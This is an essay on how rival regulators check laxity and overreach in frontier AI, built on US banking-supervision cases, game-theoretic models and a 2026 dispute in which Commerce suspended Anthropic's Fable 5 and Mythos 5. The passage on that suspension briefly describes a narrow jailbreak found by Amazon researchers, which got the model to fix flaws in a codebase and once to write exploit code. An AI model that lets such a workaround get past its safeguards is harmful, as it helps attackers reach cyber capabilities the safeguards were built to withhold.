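Regulators of frontier AI often have conflicting interests but seldom need each other's agreement. Commerce imposed its licence requirement on Fable 5 without the consent of the FTC or the European Commission. If Commerce had needed another agency's consent, it would have been harder for it to overreach, but also to stop a dangerous model, as under the "any can clear" rule.

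### Leaving the work to someone else

In Ting's model, a political superior decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies then choose their policies or how hard to work. A second agency can help the superior when the first doesn't share the superior's goals, but each may leave the work to the other.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose each agency gains 10 when a danger is found, whoever finds it. A search costs 5 and finds the danger 80% of the time. An agency on its own will search, because the expected benefit of 8 exceeds the cost, and it will miss 20% of dangers.

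With two agencies, a search is useful only when the other agency doesn't find the danger. If one is certain to search, the other gains only 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 by searching too, so it does nothing and the public is no safer. If neither knows what the other will do, they reach a balance when each searches about 47% of the time, because the expected benefit then equals the cost:

8 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.47) ≈ 5

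Each finds the danger 37.5% of the time. Together they miss 0.625², or 39%, nearly twice as many as one agency alone.

Ambition would make officials less likely to rely on a rival agency if they got credit only for dangers their own agency found. But it would also give them more reason to raise an alarm about a harmless model.

### Two examiners for the same bank

American banking allows a direct comparison of two regulators applying the same rules. Since the Riegle Act of 1994, state and federal regulators have taken turns examining most state-chartered banks. The federal examiner comes from either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The rating is called CAMELS after the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

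Comparing the average ratings of two agencies would normally reveal little, because banks can choose their regulator, and a lenient agency may simply attract different banks. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by comparing ratings of the same bank as the examiners alternated. The timetable runs on fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months, so federal examiners don't arrive just when a bank gets into trouble. The main sample covered state banks with under $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

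Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly undid this by upgrading more often. The gap was widest in the management rating, which probably leaves examiners the most discretion. After federal examinations, banks reported more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that federal examiners made banks correct their problems.

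State examiners reversed federal downgrades, and they became even more lenient, compared with federal examiners, when the local economy was weak. A sensible division of work, with a quick state check followed by a thorough federal one, would not explain either pattern. Local unemployment was the strongest predictor of leniency, and shortages of money and skilled staff also played a part. The data did not support the theory that state examiners were corrupt or were hoping for jobs in the industry.

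Leniency seems to have done harm. States whose examiners were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay government aid after the financial crisis. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because a poor local economy could cause both lenient examinations and bank failures. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that an individual bank was more likely to fail later when the gap between its examiners' ratings was wider.

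Before 1994, both examiners examined these banks in every period. Congress then had them alternate to reduce the burden on the banks, and supervision became considerably more lenient. A strict examiner therefore restrained a lax one better when both worked at the same time than when they took turns, which let the lax one reverse the strict one's decisions.

### Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank with about $300 billion in assets, also had two regulators. Its main supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), the part of the Treasury responsible for thrifts, banks that specialise in home loans. The FDIC insured the deposits, so it had a strong motive to prevent a failure. In 2008 it estimated that liquidating the bank would cost about $41.5 billion, and its insurance fund held about $45 billion.

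OTS examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, many of them in its lending standards, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011). Yet the agency did not discuss enforcement internally until 2008. Its director, John Reich, called the bank "my largest constituent" in a May 2007 email.

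The FDIC needed permission from OTS to examine Washington Mutual more closely. Under a 2002 agreement, it had to show that a bank posed a heightened risk before sending in extra examiners. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) calls this logic circular, because the FDIC needed the information from examiners to assess the risk. In 2005 OTS kept FDIC examiners out of the bank's subprime affiliate. In 2006 it refused their request, then gave them limited access two months later. In 2007 it let them in but wouldn't let them read home loan files.

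The FDIC also could not raise the bank's insurance premiums to reflect its own concerns. The regulations tied premiums mainly to the OTS rating and the bank's capital, so the FDIC's internal warnings had almost no effect on them.

| Assessment period | FDIC's internal grade (A best, E worst) | OTS rating (1 best, 5 worst) | Premium paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | B | 2 | $0 |
| July 2004 | B/C | 2 | $0 |
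| June 2007 | C | 2 | $0 |
| March 2008 | D | 3 | $9.1 million |
| June 2008 | E | 3 | $42.2 million |

Better access might not have been enough. Until 2008 the FDIC agreed with OTS's ratings because borrowers were still repaying the risky loans. The two agencies disagreed about access long before they disagreed about the bank's overall condition, so for several years the FDIC made much of the same mistake as OTS.

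The FDIC changed its view after building a new model of how much capital a bank would need to absorb future losses. In July 2008 it urged OTS to make Washington Mutual raise another $5 billion, and OTS refused. In August it said the bank deserved a 4, the rating for a troubled bank, and OTS refused again. When the FDIC's chairman, Sheila Bair, told the bank about the disagreement in September, Reich emailed a deputy: "I cannot believe the continuing audacity of this woman."

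The FDIC could legally take enforcement action itself, but its officials told the inspectors that persuasion was easier. To act, the FDIC first had to make a written recommendation to OTS, wait 60 days, and then get approval from its own board, where the director of OTS had a seat. In an emergency it could skip the wait, but it still needed the board's approval. If it had made a formal recommendation on 21 July, when it wrote to OTS about the capital, the 60 days would have ended on 19 September.

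OTS finally agreed to the lower rating on 18 September 2008, after depositors had begun a second run on Washington Mutual, and closed the bank a week later. The FDIC avoided a loss only because JPMorgan Chase bought the bank for $1.9 billion. The Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General thought OTS should have acted sooner, but called it speculative to say that this would have saved the bank.

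OTS officials had plenty of the ambition Madison relied on, and the means to act on it, but they used it against the FDIC, which was trying to correct them. American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed* reported that congressional investigators concluded OTS had put more effort into blocking the FDIC than into regulating Washington Mutual.

The obstacles were useful because they spared banks duplicate examinations and limited what a nervous insurer could do. OTS wanted to rehabilitate the bank, while the FDIC wanted to deal with it before its value fell. An insurer free to act on that preference might sometimes close a bank that could have recovered. But limiting the FDIC in this way also made it easier for OTS to be lax.

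Congress responded by abolishing OTS. HousingWire's *Senate subcommittee recommends complete dismantling of OTS* describes how the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, to absorb OTS's work by July 2011. Abolishing the lax regulator did not in itself resolve the inspectors' complaint about access. The inspectors recommended that the FDIC revisit the 2002 agreement, and the FDIC agreed.

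### Firms that choose their regulator

A firm that can change regulators can weaken the strict ones without capturing any of them. Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and became a thrift, which put both the bank and its parent company under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). It moved $88.9 billion of assets, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS*. OTS approved the conversion on 5 March 2007.

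Countrywide said it wanted a single main regulator for efficiency, as National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Plans Thrift Conversion* reported. That was a real advantage, since the Comptroller had supervised the bank while the Federal Reserve supervised its parent. But a Washington Post investigation, quoted in the blog Don the Libertarian Democrat (2008), reported that Countrywide had felt under pressure from its regulators and that OTS had promised more flexible oversight of its mortgage lending. OTS was funded by fees from the firms it regulated, so a large new one would bring it more revenue.

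Both explanations could be true, and the fees are worrying under either. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction*, an advocacy group's report, argues that both OTS and the Comptroller held back from acting against banks because they feared the banks would switch charters and take their fees elsewhere. If so, a bank could get lenient treatment without switching charters.

Some people defend letting banks choose their regulator because a bank can then leave an abusive one. The ability to switch therefore limits overreach, but it tends to make laxity worse. Merging OTS into the Comptroller's office ended the kind of switch Countrywide had made, but banks could still switch in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues note that JPMorgan Chase and its predecessor moved their main bank from a national to a state charter and back again during the years they studied.

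AI developers have less choice of regulator than banks do. A bank's regulator depends largely on its charter, but the Commission's powers depend on whether a company offers its model in the EU, so an American developer can't switch to a friendlier regulator by changing its legal form. It can stay out of the European market, but that costs far more than a new charter. Even so, the threat to leave might make a regulator cautious.

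### Agencies under one president

Farber and O'Connell (2017) argue in *Agencies as Adversaries* that conflict between American agencies is common and sometimes useful. Congress often gives agencies opposing missions, and their disputes can bring out information and serve some of the functions of constitutional checks. The obvious objection is that most of these agencies answer to the same president, who can tell them to stop fighting.

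The fight over Washington Mutual suggests that agencies can be rivals even when they belong to the same government. OTS and the FDIC were both federal agencies, and their leaders fought until the last weeks before the bank failed. But the case is an imperfect test of the objection, because the FDIC had its own board and the President had no known stake in the bank's rating. Two cabinet departments arguing over something the President cares about would be in a different position.

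Rivalry within the executive is therefore better at correcting a president's mistakes than at stopping an abuse he wants. If the President hasn't made up his mind about a model, the Departments of Commerce and War may well disagree about it, and their argument may prevent a mistake. But if he has personally ordered one of them to punish a company, the head of the other risks dismissal by resisting.

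An agency that thinks another is ignoring a dangerous model can warn the President, but it will probably give way if he prefers not to act. State governments and foreign regulators don't answer to him, so he can't suppress their disagreement as easily.

### What AI agencies would need

The banking cases suggest that to correct a lax AI regulator, a second one would need to be able to test models and demand documents itself, without first proving to the other that there is a danger. It would also need the power to act without the other's vote, and quickly enough to matter. The European Commission comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because it can now evaluate models and restrict access to them in the EU market, but the US government's voluntary vetting of new models does not.

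Giving a regulator a motive is harder, because no AI regulator stands to pay for a disaster as the FDIC pays for a failed bank. The nearest equivalent might be an agency that has to deal with the consequences, such as one that defends public computer networks against attacks that use AI. Such an agency would have reason to look for dangers that others had missed. Like a deposit insurer, it would also be inclined to intervene too early, because it would have to deal with an attack but would gain little from a useful model.

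The banking evidence is much less useful against overreach, because in both cases the regulator did too little. The more relevant idea is Persson and colleagues' requirement that two bodies with different interests agree. Requiring agreement before any action would recreate the FDIC's 60-day wait, but a legislature could let one agency block a model at once and require another's consent to keep the block in place after a few weeks. A mistaken block would then end unless the second agency agreed with it, and a justified one would delay the model for at least those few weeks.

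## How public scrutiny helps regulators resist one that overreaches

A regulator that loses nothing when another agency mistreats a company may still have reason to object, because that agency could encroach on the regulator's powers next. Its decision depends largely on whether it expects others to join in.

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) models this problem for rulers and citizens. A ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups. If both resist an abuse, the ruler falls, but a group that resists alone fails and ends up worse off than if it had not resisted. The ruler can therefore abuse one group as long as the other does not resist, and may share the proceeds with the other group to keep it from resisting.

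In Weingast's model, nobody has authority over both the ruler and the two groups. Limits on the ruler hold only if both groups see the same acts as abuses and each expects the other to resist them, even when the other isn't the victim. A ruler who foresees joint resistance has a selfish reason to respect the limits, which is why Weingast calls them self-enforcing.

AI regulators have weaker ways to resist than Weingast's citizens, because they usually cannot lift one another's orders. But they can publish test results that contradict another agency's claims, refuse to lend it staff or data, or support the company under order in court. Legislators can also hold hearings and withhold the agency's funding.

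### When resistance is worth the cost

Suppose that resisting a breach against another body costs a regulator 1 now, and that joint resistance saves it an expected loss of 0.6 in every later period. Its officials value each period at a fraction *d* of the one before, called the discount factor. To them, the future savings are worth

0.6*d* + 0.6*d*² + 0.6*d*³ + … = 0.6*d*/(1 − *d*)

Officials gain from resisting if they value the savings at more than 1, which happens when their discount factor, *d*, is above 0.625. Officials with a discount factor of 0.7 value the savings at 1.4 and will resist. Those with a discount factor of 0.6 value the savings at only 0.9, so they keep quiet.

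Even patient officials may not resist if they expect to leave office soon. If a period is a year and *d* is 0.7, savings are worth 0.92 over the next three years and 1.06 over four. An official who expects to leave within three years therefore gains nothing by resisting, and many political appointees leave sooner than that.

Doubt about whether the others will join has a similar effect. If they join with probability *p*, and resisting alone achieves nothing, the expected saving at *d* = 0.7 is 1.4*p*, so *p* must exceed 0.71 for resisting to be worthwhile. If two other bodies are both needed and each is independently 80% likely to join, the chance that both do is 64%, which is below that threshold. Officials in the other two bodies face the same calculation, so if they all expect nobody to resist, that can be enough to stop them from resisting, even if all three would prefer to resist together.

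De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, a draft of an article they published in 2005, show how the difficulty grows with the number of participants. In the simplest version of their model, each state can contribute 1 to a common project. Every contribution produces a benefit of *b*, which all the states share equally, and if any state stops contributing, the others stop for good. Cooperation can last only if the number of states is no larger than

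*b*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *bd*)

If *b* is 1.5, up to six states can cooperate when *d* is 0.6, but only three can when *d* is 0.5. A state in a large group is more tempted to contribute nothing, because it still gets nearly all of the benefit for one period. Cooperation is even harder when the states cannot see who has contributed.

States can solve this problem by creating a central government with power to punish those that don't contribute, but that government can then abuse its power over them. De Figueiredo and Weingast call these the two dilemmas of federalism and argue that easing one tends to aggravate the other. Similarly, a single strong AI regulator could stop the others from leaving a danger to somebody else, but they would have a harder time restraining it.

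### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

In de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, if the states have no prior agreement, many outcomes are stable, including one in which the central government keeps all the gains from cooperation. The states do better if they agree in advance on the least they will accept and treat anything below it as a breach. A constitution can serve this purpose by defining encroachment before it happens.

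*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) examines what such rules must be like. In its example, two buyers deal repeatedly with a seller who may cheat them, and only a boycott by both will deter the seller. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, so neither knows whether the other will boycott over a particular act. They need a common set of rules, and each must know that the other is using it.

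Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the rules must be public, clear, stable, and general enough for people to predict how they apply to new cases. The reasoning behind each ruling must also be public and must not depend on who is involved. The rules must protect each buyer often enough that boycotting on the other's behalf is worthwhile.

In the earlier example, suppose a regulator with a discount factor of 0.7 sees what it considers a breach. If the rules are vague and the others are only 60% likely to agree and join in, the expected benefit of resisting is 0.84, which is less than the loss of 1 from resisting. If published rules and reasons raise that chance to 90%, the benefit rises to 1.26, which exceeds the loss. Publication can also show that an order was justified, in which case the others have no reason to resist it.

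Hadfield and Weingast's legal order can work without a central enforcer, but it still needs someone to settle unclear cases. Their example is the Law Speaker in medieval Iceland. Commerce and the European Commission share no such person or court. Published reasons would help each predict how the other will react, but the two could still disagree about what a rule means.

Jenna Bednar's *The Robust Federation* (2009) starts from the premise that every safeguard of this kind is imperfect. Retaliation between governments, for instance, is so damaging that it is suitable only for flagrant breaches. Federations therefore also need milder safeguards, such as elections, political parties and courts, which can make up for one another's weaknesses.

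Safeguards that fail together add much less protection than independent ones, as do regulators who share a judgement. Suppose that journalists expose half of all abuses, legislators 40% and whistleblowers 30%, each independently. Together they miss 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 21%. But if all three need to see an agency's order before they can judge it, and half of the orders stay secret, they miss every abuse in the secret half and 21% of those in the other half, or about 60% overall.

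### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 was secret in this sense, although the company announced it within hours. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5, which lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

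Amazon researchers then found a narrower way around the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it on the evening of 11 June, according to a commentator's newsletter, AI Central's *Investor and Informant*. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. Amazon has invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and hosts its models, but it also sells competing ones, so its motives could have been mixed.

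Officials and Anthropic spoke by phone on Friday 12 June. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing the licence requirement. The requirement covered even foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company shut off both models worldwide because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

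Commerce did not publish the letter. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report, reprinted in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), says that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. He did cite laws allowing export controls on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority for the directive. The Act lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has regularly sent such "is informed" letters to chip companies about particular customers in China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026)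 adds that Commerce had stretched laws on transferring technology to cover merely using it.

The government gave its side of the dispute mainly through unnamed officials. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic had damaged the government's trust by not taking its request to fix the problem seriously enough. Several sources said officials had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the President's new executive order on AI. Administration officials said the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. If that was true, the government had a strong case for acting within hours, because Fable 5 was open to the general public.

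Anthropic disputed both the danger and the account of the phone calls. In a statement, the company described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source said the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

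Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute ended, gave a fuller account. It acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. But every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This would be good evidence that the technique added little danger if the tests covered everything the government had seen. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

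The two accounts are partly compatible. The technique may have been as narrow as Anthropic said, but officials who had just heard about it from six companies may not have known how far it extended. If so, the order might have been reasonable on Friday night but harder to justify a week later, after experts had examined the evidence.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce on 15 June, and talks continued for two weeks. The company trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and said it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

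Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he did so after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Access returned on 1 July.

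In its own post, Anthropic promised more, including earlier government access to important new models and computing power for government tests. It presented these commitments partly as a continuation of its existing work with the government. They may well make future releases safer. But the company negotiated them while its best products were unavailable, and officials with no legal power to demand such promises could have used the order to obtain them.

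### Which checks worked

Anthropic was the first to disclose that the order existed, announcing it to customers, reporters and legislators. A smaller developer that depended on the government's goodwill might have blamed a technical fault instead. Reporters then obtained the letter, and lawyers worked out its probable legal basis.

Legislators reacted within days, but many of them could not tell whether there had been a breach. CyberScoop's *Lawmakers leery about Trump administration's Anthropic order* collected their comments on 16 June. Senator Angus King, an independent who sits with the Democrats, called the order "pretty extreme" and wanted to see its basis. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on cybersecurity, said he would withhold judgement until he heard the government's reasons. People who might have objected together did not have enough information to agree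 on what had happened, which is the difficulty Hadfield and Weingast describe.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House went further on 18 June and sent Lutnick twelve questions. In their letter, the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they named the rule they believed he had used, which concerns technology for foreign military intelligence. They asked what facts supported using it, which tests the Commerce Department relied on, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what would end the restriction. They also asked whether the department had skipped the process the law requires for identifying new technologies to control, which involves other agencies and public notice.

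The four members asked for an answer by 26 June, the day the government partly restored access to Mythos 5. The timing is weak evidence that their request influenced the decision, because Anthropic and Commerce had been negotiating for almost two weeks by then, and the new safeguards would explain the decision just as well. Publicity may have hurried the department, but nobody outside the talks can tell how much.

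Other checks were weak or absent. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the main published accounts mention no lawsuit and no other regulator contesting the order. A lawsuit would have been difficult because federal law limits court review of export controls, and the Commission's new powers did not begin until August. Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extremely strong. That finding might have carried more weight from an agency outside Commerce, which issued the order.

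Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed AI of its own. Their response fits another result in de Figueiredo and Weingast's draft, that a central government can take more from states that would lose a lot by leaving. Europeans with a good alternative to American models would have less to fear from a Commerce order. But building one would take years, so it could not help the customers who lost access in June.

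Because Commerce published neither the order nor its evidence, outsiders cannot establish whether it overreached. They don't know whether the government had evidence that Anthropic hadn't seen, or whether it had tested rival models by the same standard. They also can't rule out retaliation. Just Security notes that some observers suspected Commerce of singling out Anthropic because of the company's dispute with the Department of War. Without stated reasons, that suspicion was hard to refute, which hurt Commerce too if its motives were sound.

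There was a legitimate argument for withholding the jailbreak technique, because publishing it would help attackers until the developer fixed the flaw. That argument doesn't justify withholding the legal authority, the standard of danger or the conditions for lifting the order. The four House members offered to hear sensitive details in a classified meeting, so Commerce could have explained its evidence to them without informing attackers.

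### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was handled differently that month. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to vetted partners and postponed the full public launch. Sobhan reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

An informal request has advantages. OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product that people already relied on or bar its own foreign employees from using it. Officials could change the terms with a phone call as they learned more. If the request was a mistake, it probably did less harm than the order against Anthropic.

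But the request left outsiders even less to examine than Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which at least had a date, a signature, citations to laws and a rule that the company could be accused of breaking. An informal request doesn't need any of these. A court may have no decision to review, and the government can say that the company chose to cooperate. Other regulators can't easily call such a request a breach when nobody will say what the government asked for or on what authority.

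It is hard to judge how voluntary OpenAI's cooperation was. After Commerce's order against Anthropic, any company that received such a request could reasonably fear the same treatment if it refused, even if nobody threatened it. A formal order against one developer can therefore make informal requests to others more effective without adding anything to the public record.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), both companies pressed the administration to set a process for reviewing new models instead of deciding case by case. Anthropic had already said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process based on technical facts and established by statute. Large developers also benefit from predictable rules that they helped write, so their agreement doesn't show that such rules would protect the public.

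Congress can ask about informal requests to developers even when a court cannot review them. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* describes a later letter from Democratic senators that questioned the administration's whole approach to limiting access to advanced models. Such questions would be easier to answer if officials kept a simple register of their requests to delay or restrict a model. They could record the date, the reason, the authority they rely on and when the request will lapse, then publish the entry once secrecy is no longer necessary.

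### Whistleblowers, inquiries and reasons

Whistleblowers can reveal facts that neither a company nor a regulator wants to publish. Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report that someone has broken the law. Where few laws apply, an engineer who sees a model show dangerous abilities during testing may have no violation to report, and therefore no protection. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* describes a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would also protect employees who report security vulnerabilities or failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers from AI. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the problem existed.

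The proposal also deals with an agency that ignores complaints. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would go to the Department of Labor first, but could take the case to federal court if the department made no final decision within 180 days. Asterisk concedes that a hostile department could rush out a poor decision before the deadline. Even then, the department would have committed itself to a position that others could criticise.

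These protections would mainly help against lax regulation, because they expose dangers inside companies that regulators have missed or ignored. They would have done little for Anthropic in June, when Amazon had already reported the danger and the unanswered question was whether it justified the order. The useful witness would have been someone inside the government who knew how strong the evidence was. A separate federal law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, protects most civilian government employees who disclose an abuse of authority. But they must disclose classified information through approved channels, such as an agency's inspector general, whom the President can dismiss.

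A report from an insider or a competitor may also be wrong. Jassy's call to Bessent shows how quickly a warning from one company can lead to action against another. Regulators need to take such warnings seriously, but they need someone without a commercial interest to test them soon afterwards.

Legislators conducting an inquiry need similar help. They can demand a technical report, but few could tell whether a jailbreak gave attackers anything new. Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 but stopped funding it in 1995. Asterisk suggests reviving it or building something similar, and giving state attorneys general access to technical experts through the FTC. Experts working for Congress could have compared Fable 5 with other models without relying on Anthropic or Commerce.

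Requiring agencies to give reasons for their decisions would make all these checks more effective, because whistleblowers could contradict a stated reason and legislators could test it. The twelve questions from the House could nearly serve as a template for what an agency should explain. The question about other models is especially useful, because an agency that states a general standard must either apply it to a favoured company or explain why it hasn't.

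Officials can satisfy such a duty with vague phrases about national security, and an emergency may not leave time to write a careful justification. A legislature could accept a one-page statement at first and require a full one within, say, ten days, with the order lapsing if the full statement is not provided. If that rule had applied in June, Commerce would have had to provide its full statement by the 22nd, more than a week before it lifted the control. If the law also required a second agency's consent to keep a block in place, that agency could assess the statement when deciding whether to consent.

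Scrutiny of a lax regulator needs a different trigger, because an agency that does nothing issues no order for others to question. The law could require a regulator that receives a credible warning to record why it decided not to act. This rule might have brought the Megaspeed chip investigation to light before newspapers did. But it would also give nervous officials a reason to act on weak warnings, since blocking a model might look easier to defend than a written decision not to act.

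### Party loyalty and the 2026 elections

In their 2006 article *Separation of Parties, Not Powers*, Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that American politicians compete mainly as members of parties, not as members of Congress or the executive, so legislators do not automatically restrain the executive. When one party controls both branches, its legislators gain little by embarrassing their president, and they scrutinize the executive less. Scrutiny increases when the opposition controls at least one chamber.

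Party loyalty changes how much a legislator loses by resisting in the earlier example. If a legislator from the President's party loses 2, through lost favours or a primary challenge, the discount factor has to exceed 0.77 instead of 0.625. A legislator from the opposing party may lose nothing or even gain by resisting, but then other people learn less from the objection, since the legislator might have made it whether or not the order was justified.

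Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in June 2026, and reactions to the Anthropic order partly followed party lines. The harshest comments that CyberScoop gathered came from Democrats and from King. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, supported treating AI's cyber abilities as a national security matter but warned against disadvantaging American companies. The bipartisan House letter is evidence against a simple version of Levinson and Pildes' argument. But a letter, unlike a subpoena, cannot compel an answer, and the majority party usually decides whether to issue a subpoena.

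In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. From January 2027 they will control the committees that can demand the documents behind the June decisions. They will need Republican votes to overturn an order by statute over the President's veto, because an override takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber.

If Levinson and Pildes are right, scrutiny should increase sharply, and Democrats' early promises fit that prediction. Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey predicting that Congress will need "new forests for all of the subpoenas". Incoming Democratic leaders plan to investigate chip exports, and Democrats and outside groups also want inquiries into AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. The first two subjects mostly concern whether the government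 has been too lax. It is less clear how much effort the new majority will put into investigating whether the government went too far against Anthropic.

Republicans had begun to apply some pressure of their own before the new Congress met. On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. He did so after the election and during a scandal about Nvidia's chief executive, when silence may have become riskier than criticism. Party loyalty may also be weaker on China than on other subjects.

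Rivalry within a party can also hinder public scrutiny. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Several committees might uncover more than a single panel would, but each could also leave it to another to investigate the Anthropic order.

Evidence that the new majority makes scrutiny more effective would include obtaining the full June letter, the tests behind it and the messages about GPT-5.6, and publishing findings that sometimes favour the administration. The number of hearings it holds would not settle the question. A harder test will come when a Democratic Congress has to decide whether to investigate a Democratic president's AI regulators as vigorously.

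## What courts can and cannot stop

Congress can investigate a regulator's order but needs a new statute to overturn it. A judge can suspend an order within weeks. How well that protects a company depends partly on how far judges defer to the regulator and whether the regulator has a second legal basis for the same action. Both factors mattered in 2026, when Anthropic challenged the Department of War in two federal courts and got opposite results.

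### From filing to judgment

A company that wants to challenge an American regulator first needs a law that lets it sue, usually the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. Under the APA, a person harmed by an agency's final decision can ask a federal district court to set it aside. Some statutes send challenges to a particular court instead. Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a party that receives notice of its exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026).

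The Department of War had used both this Act and an older statute against Anthropic, so the company filed two cases on 9 March 2026. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not take the whole dispute to the D.C. Circuit because an appeals court generally can't be the first to hear other federal claims.

Under the APA, judges rule only on whether an agency's decision is legal, but they can set it aside as unlawful if it is "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

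Because a full review takes months, the company usually asks the court to suspend the order in the meantime. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, reduced this choice to a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). Applied to a regulator's order, it tells the court to suspend the order if

*P* × *C* > (1 − *P*) × *G*

where *P* is the company's chance of winning in the end, *C* is the harm to the company if an unlawful order stays in force, and *G* is the harm to the government and the public if the court suspends a lawful one. If the company has a 60% chance of winning, the court should suspend the order unless *G* is more than one and a half times *C*. If its chance is only 30%, *C* has to be more than 2.3 times *G*.

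Courts rarely put numbers on these harms, but the formula helps explain why the two courts treated Anthropic differently at this stage. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after the company sued. Her order left the department free to switch to another AI supplier, which kept *G* small. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to decide a similar request and refused it on 8 April. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained vital AI technology during a war.

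The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite the case and heard it on 19 May, but took another four months to decide it. Both courts took about half a year from filing to judgment, 171 days in California and 200 in Washington.

Courts can do much less about a regulator that is too lax. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A court can order an agency to act if a statute requires a specific step, but it seldom can if the statute leaves the choice to the agency. Someone who sued Commerce for ignoring a dangerous model would also have to show that its inaction harmed them personally. A second regulator is therefore usually a better check on lax enforcement than a court.

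### Deference after *Loper Bright*

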